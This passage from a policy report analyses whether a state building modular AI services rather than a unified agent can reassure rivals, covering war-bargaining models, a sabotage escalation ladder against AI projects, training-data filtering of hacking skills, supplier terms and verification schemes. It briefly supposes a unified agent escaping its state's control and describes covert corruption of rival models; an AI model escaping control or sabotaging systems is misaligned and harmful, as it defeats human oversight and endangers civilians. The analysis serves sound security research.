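Here *p*₁ is A's chance of winning a war now and *p*₂ is its chance from next year on. The damage war does to B is *c*, measured in years of control over all the waters, and δ is how much B values next year compared with this year. Suppose δ = 0.9, *c* = 2, and A's chance of winning jumps from 30% to 60%. The left side is 0.54 − 0.30 = 0.24 and the right side is 0.02, so B attacks. A could offer B all the waters this year, but from next year it would demand 80% of them. That peace is worth 2.8 to B, compared with 5 for fighting now.

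Now suppose A's chance of winning rises by the same 30 points, but over ten years, at three points a year. In the first year the left side is 0.9 × 0.33 − 0.30 = −0.003, which is below 0.02, and it keeps falling. So A can give B enough each year to make peace the better choice. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found that large, rapid shifts in power also drive pre-emptive attacks and disputes over assets that make their owner stronger, such as strategic territory.

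This also makes conversion time important, because it affects how suddenly A can gain military power. Civilian AI services might make A richer over decades, which by itself is unlikely to provoke a war. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, point out that economic growth very rarely causes large and rapid shifts in power. But if A could recombine its services in a few months, it could turn ten years of gradual growth into a sudden military gain.

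*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) explains why secrecy would make this worse. Most large, rapid shifts in power come from military investment that a state chooses to make. If rivals can see the investment, the threat of preventive war deters it and there is peace. If they can't, a state may be tempted to build in secret and reveal the result once it is finished, and a rival that knows this may attack without conclusive evidence. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, describes their example, the 2003 invasion of Iraq, in which the American government wrongly believed that Saddam Hussein had a nuclear programme. A rival could likewise attack A over a conversion that A had never begun.

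Powell adds that a state may prefer to fight if maintaining the defences needed for deterrence forever would cost more than trying to remove the threat. If A could convert its services to military use at any time, B could never safely reduce those defences.

These models explain why B might attack, but they don't show that an attack is likely. In 1914 German leaders feared Russia's growing strength, yet Fearon thinks this fear mostly made them more willing to risk a war that also had other causes. He also points out that a rising state may gain by limiting or giving away some of its new strength, since this might avert an attack. For example, A could share its design service with B, which would narrow the gap between them but also help B design weapons.

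B can also take a middle course between trusting A and going to war. *Hedging for Better Bets* models a declining state that does this by practising limited containment. A hostile rising state then gains less by pretending to be friendly, so friendly behaviour becomes better evidence of friendly intentions. In this model, such signals can prevent war even when the shift in power is large. B might therefore trade with A while building its own defences, and learn more from A's restraint than if it had done neither.

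### Would B sabotage a services programme?

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to AI and finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to prevent such a war. In the arrangement they describe, no state tries to dominate the others through AI, because it expects them to disable the project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

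They describe a ladder of possible attacks that starts with spying, followed by covert sabotage, such as corrupting a model or making its chips fail more often. Open cyberattacks on data centres come next, then physical attacks on the data centres or their power plants. The highest level includes attacks on many data centres at once and threats against targets unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues intend the threat of sabotage for a state seeking a "strategic monopoly", meaning complete dominance over its rivals. They want to spare data centres that only run AI services for consumers, and they hope greater openness would let rivals identify these. They also recommend that states bring AI into their own armed forces. By that standard, A's shipping and planning services would not be obvious targets, even if they supported an ordinary drone force.

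Separate services could still qualify. One route to such a monopoly is what Hendrycks and colleagues call an intelligence recursion, in which AI carries out AI research with no people involved. Their example is 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at about 100 times human speed. They define a recursion as a whole population of AIs designing the next generation, so it doesn't require a single agent that improves itself. Drexler's services for developing other services could meet this definition if A had enough of them. A's network service might qualify separately, because Hendrycks and colleagues' possible superweapons include a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure.

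In practice, B would decide for itself. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, a state can expect sabotage if any rival believes that the state's project poses an unacceptable risk. The ease of recombining services weakens the exemption for consumer services, because a data centre used to book berths this month could be used to plan convoys the next.

B might well discover the conversion by spying. Hendrycks and colleagues think that a single unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most AI companies, and A's engineers also have to talk to one another. Stopping the conversion would be harder. Their case for sabotage is strongest against a huge, concentrated project, which satellites can see and would be extremely expensive to bury. But once A has trained its services, it can run copies in many ordinary data centres. To disable them all, B would have to go straight to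 the top of the escalation ladder, and might shut down A's hospitals along with its drones.

B could instead attack the integration layer, for example by corrupting the orchestrator or the shared record of where everything is. A could probably restore the software from copies, so B might gain only a short delay. A services programme is therefore a poor fit for this kind of deterrence. B might leave it alone for lack of a good target, or might feel compelled to launch a much larger attack than a single project would have provoked.

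A nuclear-armed B might also have less to fear than the paper assumes. Fearon, one of the contributors to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), doubts that even very advanced AI could reliably destroy a well-prepared opponent's nuclear forces or provide a perfect defence against them, because both tasks are extremely complicated and nobody could test a solution under real conditions. The defender could also use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and disconnect important systems from any network. Hendrycks and colleagues take the opposite possibility seriously, and mention AI that could locate missile submarines or mobile launchers.

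If Fearon is right, A could have a far larger economy and a far better conventional army than B and still be unable to invade it safely. But another contributor, Karl Mueller, points out that leaders act on what they believe. B might attack because it feared that A was about to gain the ability to disarm it in a first strike, even if no such strike was possible.

Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger may be a long period in which states can't tell how much progress their rivals have made. Services could prolong this period, because a state could improve them and the links between them for years without its rival ever knowing whether they had become a military system. A unified agent might at least have a recognisable date of completion.

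### What partial reassurance is worth

A's choice of services can still reassure B. Suppose B thinks that a unified agent has a 10% chance of escaping A's control, that services have a 1% chance, and that A has a 20% chance of deliberately attacking in either case. If the two dangers are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.90 × 0.80 = 28% with an agent and 1 − 0.99 × 0.80 ≈ 21% with services. If B would resort to sabotage at anything above 25%, A's choice of services prevents it, even though B fears a deliberate attack as much as before.

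B also knows better how to handle the danger it still fears, because it can deter and bargain with A's leaders. If Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence will survive advanced AI, services would remove much of the danger that deterrence can't prevent and leave mostly the kind that nuclear powers have lived with for decades. This is the best argument that services reassure rivals, and it holds even if the services are easy to recombine.

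This conclusion depends on A's leaders being no more likely to attack when they trust their AI. They may be cautious partly because they fear that a powerful agent would turn on them as well as on the rival. If dependable services raised the chance of a deliberate attack from 20% to 28%, the total danger would be about 29%, slightly higher than with the agent.

Weak signals can also add up. Choosing services raised B's estimate only from 50% to 53% when recomposition was easy, but six independent signals of that strength would raise it to about 69%. However, a government willing to fake one of them would probably fake the rest. B would learn more from one restriction that A could not quickly undo.

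## Restrictions meant to keep services apart

A could train its models without military skills, accept suppliers that forbid military use, divide its services among organisations that depend on one another, or let B check how A connects and uses the services. A restriction helps B if it makes conversion slower or easier to notice, but it helps little if A can lift it while its factories are building the drones.

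### Leaving abilities out in training

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model it had deliberately made worse at hacking. Moonshot was about to publish the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone could download and run it. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reports that the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data and from the practice tasks on which the model learned by trial and error, but kept general programming.

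Moonshot then tested its models on finding and exploiting software flaws. A similar version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released model solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model still succeeded more than twice as often as K3.

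Moonshot aimed only to avoid advancing what freely available models could do. A rival open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7% on the same test, so the cuts kept K3.1 Pro's score below that of a model anyone could already download. B would want a restriction on A's network service to do much more than that.

The filter probably achieved so little because finding flaws depends mostly on understanding code, an ability Moonshot wanted to keep. Kimi K3's history also supports this explanation. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, and its British counterpart found that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the strongest American models reached 28.5. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Moonshot may have trained K3 largely on the outputs of Anthropic's Claude. A White House adviser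 has accused the company of copying in this way. Claude's filters block advanced hacking requests, so such outputs would contain little about attacks.

If that explanation is right, K3 had already been through an accidental version of the same filter. Moonshot then gave K3's successor much more training and deliberately left out the hacking material. The score still rose by almost 48 points, so a filter that works on one generation of models may be much less effective on the next.

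Experiments show that when developers train a finished model to refuse a subject or "unlearn" it, a small amount of further training often restores the knowledge. Leaving the material out from the start generally works better, because the model has less to recover. But someone with the missing documents and enough computing power can still train the model on them, and a capable model may be able to use them if they are included in its instructions. Most of this research has used models far smaller than K3.1 Pro, and much of it concerns facts about dangerous biology, which may be easier to leave out than a skill like finding flaws.

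A's armed forces would have the missing documents, and they might not need to retrain a model. Moonshot measured the effect of its cuts by comparing the released model with one without the cuts, so it had built both. A developer in A could publish the weaker model and give the stronger one to the government. Nothing suggests that Moonshot did this, but a rival that tested only the published model could not tell whether a developer had done so.

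Publishing the weights makes the restriction unusually easy to check. B's engineers could download the model and test it, as the American and British institutes did with K3. They could also try to restore the missing ability and time the work, which would give B an estimate of one part of A's conversion time. B would need permission to do either if A kept the model on its own servers. However, nobody can recall a published model, and Baptista points out that its developer is less able to monitor its use or update its safeguards.

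Filtering would also hamper A's own defenders. Moonshot argues that open models help organisations find weaknesses in their own software, including old systems that get little attention, and a filtered model will find fewer of these weaknesses. Filtering would harm A's shipping service less but would also achieve less, because so little of the service's skill is specifically military. Filtering suits knowledge with few civilian uses, such as how to make a nerve agent.

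The filter is weaker still because A could retrain its models while its factories were building the drones. It might therefore delay only a cyber operation, and hacking is the skill whose loss would most hurt A's defenders.

Governments also restrict AI abilities for reasons other than reassuring rivals. In the same month, China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of tools that find software flaws. Rules like these keep an ability from foreigners but leave the country's own government free to use it.

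### Suppliers' terms

A supplier can make a service narrow by forbidding certain uses in its contract. If the service runs on the supplier's own computers, the supplier can also switch it off.

By 25 September 2025 Microsoft had disabled some cloud storage and AI services used by a unit of Israel's defence ministry, according to Dawn's *Microsoft disables services to Israel defense unit after review* (2025). On 6 August The Guardian, working with +972 and Local Call, had reported that an Israeli military surveillance agency was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft (2025) replied on 15 August that its standard terms prohibited such use, and hired a law firm to investigate.

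Microsoft promises not to read its customers' content, so the investigators did not look at what the unit had stored. Brad Smith, the company's president, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the investigators had relied on Microsoft's own financial records, emails and other business documents. These supported parts of The Guardian's report, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands. Smith thanked the newspaper, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not access.

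The promise that persuades customers to trust a cloud company therefore also makes its terms hard to enforce. Microsoft acted because people talked to journalists, and a smaller or more loyal group might have kept quiet. The announcement came seven weeks after the article, which is long enough for a customer to copy its files to another supplier. Microsoft also withdrew only some of its services. Smith said that the company would keep protecting Israel's cyber security, and Amnesty International noted that it still supplied the ministry with other products, some for military purposes. The same exception, if a supplier made it for A, would cover the network service.

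Anthropic has tried to hold its own government to its terms, whereas Microsoft was enforcing its terms against a foreign customer. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, and later sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance inside the United States. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). In February 2026 President Trump and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, accused the company of endangering national security, and the government labelled it a supply chain risk.

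Anthropic challenged the label in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two separate legal grounds. In August, a judge in California found that one of the designations was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. That ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and barring contractors from using it in defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering a further appeal.

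The majority in Washington held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" so that Claude would not do work the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary. In this report's terms, the Pentagon feared that a supplier might make a model narrow by training after the customer had refused to let it be narrow by permission. Restrictions made by training are harder to undo, so the kind the Pentagon feared would reassure a rival most.

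So far, a supplier can refuse to sell to its own government on any terms but its own, and neither ruling made Anthropic change its terms. But Anthropic lost its military business by refusing, and the government could turn to competing models such as Grok. A military rival gains only the time the army spends replacing one model with another, which may be months on classified networks. A government at war might not allow even that delay, especially if it owned the supplier or could requisition its products.

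The terms also allow many military uses. Anthropic's two limits concern weapons that act without people and surveillance of Americans. They would not have prevented the military from using Claude to plan supplies, summarise intelligence or help officers choose targets abroad, and Claude was part of Maven. If A's suppliers set the same two limits and A fully obeyed them, A could still use all four services in a war against B.

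B can read published terms and, in a country with open courts, follow disputes about them. B learned from the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon that the American military wanted fewer restrictions than its supplier did. But the refusal was expensive for Anthropic, not the government, so by the logic of costly signalling it is evidence about the company's intentions. A supplier that quietly agrees to everything leaves no public record.

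### Dividing the services

A government can get round one reluctant supplier more easily than several that each control something essential. Drexler's 2019 report briefly suggests that policy might favour either concentrating strong AI capabilities, which would help with central control, or dividing complementary ones across organisations, which could make institutions more transparent to one another and more interdependent. He is discussing AI research and does not develop the idea, but it applies naturally to A's services.

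Suppose a different company runs each of the four services, and each company independently has a 20% chance of refusing military work. The chance that at least one refuses, leaving A's drone project without a service it needs, is 1 − 0.8<sup>4</sup>, or about 59%. If three competing companies offer each service instead, A loses a service only when all three refuse, which has a probability of 0.2<sup>3</sup>, or 0.8%. The chance of losing at least one of the four services is then about 3%.

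| Companies offering each service | A lacks at least one service if each company has a 20% chance of refusing | A lacks at least one service if each company has a 5% chance of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| One | 59% | 19% |
| Two | 15% | 1% |
| Three | 3% | 0.05% |

The right-hand column may be more accurate, because companies that have watched a competitor lose its contracts will probably refuse less often. They would also tend to give in together if the government threatened all of them with the same law.

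Division therefore works only where A has no substitute. Drexler expects substitutes to be common because developers will be able to train and run any given design as many times as they like, which makes it hard for any one organisation to remain the only source of a service. Suppliers could try to act together, and Kreps and colleagues' collection includes a proposal for an "AI cartel" that would distinguish military from civilian applications. If every capable supplier belonged, A would have no other source, but the members' own governments could still pressure them.

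Dividing services between countries would restrict A more, because A's government cannot give orders to a foreign company. If A ran the shipping and design services and B ran the planning and network services for both countries, B could see what A was planning without inspectors, because A's requests would arrive on B's computers. A could undo the arrangement by stealing the weights or training replacements, though B might notice that A had trained replacements when A's requests declined. A would probably never agree to the arrangement, because it would be showing its economic plans to its rival every day and relying on that rival to find the vulnerabilities in A's networks. A neutral third country would be a more likely host.

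Mutual dependence could keep the peace, because each side would lose the other's services in a war. But this restraint depends on how long each side expects the exchange to last. Suppose side A would gain 30 from a war with side B, after subtracting the damage, and expects the exchange of services to be worth 5 a year to it for the next ten years. War would end the exchange, so A would lose 50 to gain 30 and is better off at peace. If A comes to believe that B will cut off the services in two years anyway, it would lose only 10 by going to war, and attacking looks worthwhile.

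Something like this happened in the summer of 1941, when the United States, which supplied most of Japan's oil, stopped selling it in response to Japanese expansion. Japan's leaders had to choose between giving up their conquests and seizing oil elsewhere before their stocks ran down, and in December they attacked. Dependence had not restrained them earlier, and once they risked running out of oil, they had a reason to hurry. A country can replace an AI service more easily than oil, because it can build its own in months if it has the chips and the engineers. A cut-off would therefore leave it less desperate, but its dependence would also restrain it less.

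### Checking the connections

If A keeps all four services at home, B could ask to see how A connects them. The connections would show whether the shipping service works for a port or an army, but full access to them would also expose the army's secrets.

Drexler proposes structured transparency, in which a state reveals particular facts in a form its rival can verify and keeps the rest hidden. *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* calls the hidden part "constrained opacity". In *Security without dystopia*, Drexler (2024) applies the same approach to governments at home, where rules would control who could see what and for how long.

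To check A's services, A and B could agree on a short program that searches the orchestrator's records for forbidden connections, such as one between the shipping service and a store of artillery shells. Engineers from both countries would read the program to make sure it does nothing else. A would then run it on hardware that produces a cryptographic signature, proving that only this program examined the records. B would receive the signature and a yes or no answer, but would never see the records.

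Even answers this short can reveal secrets if B asks enough questions. Suppose A moves somewhere between 0 and 1,023 tonnes of ammunition in a month, and B may ask whether the figure is above any level it chooses. B asks about 511 first, then about the middle of whichever half remains, and so on. Ten questions are enough to find the exact tonnage, since 2<sup>10</sup> is 1,024. The two governments would have to fix the questions in advance and limit how often B could ask them.

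Daley considers a related case, an agreement between the United States and China to declare large AI training runs. He argues that monitoring should be "filterable", meaning that the system separates evidence of compliance from everything else, and that the inspected state can verify what the other side collected and kept. Researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six limited tasks, but Daley thinks it is still conjecture whether this can work against a determined state. Answers that look harmless now may also reveal more later, when B has better AI to combine them with satellite pictures and job advertisements.

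Daley expects this to produce a vicious circle. Country A fears espionage, so it restricts what it discloses. Country B is then less certain that A is complying, and B's more suspicious politicians use that uncertainty to demand closer inspection, which makes A more afraid of espionage. Better monitoring technology doesn't necessarily break the circle, because it also helps B spy. Daley recommends that the two countries start testing monitoring methods together before they negotiate. Scientists did this for nuclear tests, but it took two decades, and AI will develop too quickly to allow that much time.

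Connections are also easier to hide than large training runs. An orchestrator is ordinary software, so A could show one copy to B's inspectors and run another on a military network. The signature proves that the program searched the records A gave it, but it can't prove that A has no other records, just as inspecting Iraq's declared sites could not rule out secret ones.

Such an agreement would bind A's government directly and its companies through national law. A could end it in a day by refusing further checks, but B would know at once, as it would not if A retrained a model or pressured a supplier. The refusal would start B's response early, though it wouldn't prove conversion to military use.

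### Managing conduct

Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states manage what a rival does when they cannot verify what it possesses. Peczeli (2024) similarly recommends that arms control for new technologies in general set guardrails and reduce the risk of unintended conflict while letting states keep competing. It should not try to limit the development of a technology or how deeply states integrate it.

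For A and B, this would mean rules about actions that each can see or feel the effects of. They might agree not to break into each other's hospitals, power grids or nuclear command systems, and not to keep more than a certain number of armed drones near the border. Such rules apply to whoever controls the forces. They don't cover software, so A can connect its services however it likes. B doesn't need to see any code, so A doesn't have to expose any secrets.

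The drawback is that B detects violations late, though how late depends on the rule. If A promises not to attack B's power grid, B learns of a violation when the power fails. A rule about where forces may go can give B some warning, because an army has to move before it attacks. The peace treaty between Israel and Egypt sets such rules for particular zones, and inspectors check the forces there. Daley similarly argues that a system provides information but no warning if it catches a forbidden training run only after the developer has copied the finished model.

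Even prompt notice may not give B enough time. If A needs two weeks to bring its drones to the border and B sees them leave their bases, B has two weeks to respond, but in the earlier example it needed nine months to prepare a defence. A rule about conduct therefore protects B only if B already has its defence ready and can use the two weeks to put its crews on alert.

The defensive stability Drexler argues for would provide those defences. Both sides would have deployed enough defensive systems, with enough verification, that neither could gain by attacking. This would not keep A's services apart, but it would make a successful recombination less dangerous, so B could tolerate more uncertainty about what A's orchestrator was doing.

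Drexler argues in *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* that the many people who object that defence is often more expensive than attack are assuming both sides build on roughly the same scale. If B needs three interceptors for every drone, it can stop A's sixty drones with 180 interceptors, which automated factories could easily make. But A has automated factories too. If they made 6,000 drones, B would need 18,000 interceptors, and still more if A ordered more drones. Drexler therefore combines mass production of defences with verification that nobody is producing attacking forces to match, which again raises the problem of inspecting factories that could make either.

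*Coercive Cooperation* illustrates the incentives with rough numbers. If both sides cooperate on defence, each gets 95. A side that successfully dominates the other gets 100 and leaves its rival with −100, while an open race could end anywhere between those extremes. On these figures, a government that could cheat without being caught would do so, because 100 is more than 95. But if the other side has a chance *q* of noticing in time, and the resulting race is worth 0 on average, cheating is worth 100 × (1 − *q*). That is less than 95 if *q* is above 5%, so even poor monitoring would be enough to deter cheating.

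That result relies heavily on Drexler's assumption that abundance makes domination hardly better than cooperation. He concedes that the figures may undervalue the joy of crushing an adversary or recovering sacred territory. If domination were worth 200 to A's leaders, B would need a better than 52% chance of catching a secret conversion in time, and recomposition may not leave enough traces to give B that chance. Drexler also lists obstacles that no payoff can represent. Governments may not realise that a stable defence is possible, their armed forces are organised around winning, and each side fears that the other will exploit any concession.

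States would not have to overcome all of this at once. Drexler expects provably secure software to come first. It would block the attack A could prepare fastest, and B could install it without A's agreement and without threatening anyone. But a proof covers only one particular program and the properties someone thought to specify, and B's hospitals and power stations will run older software for years.
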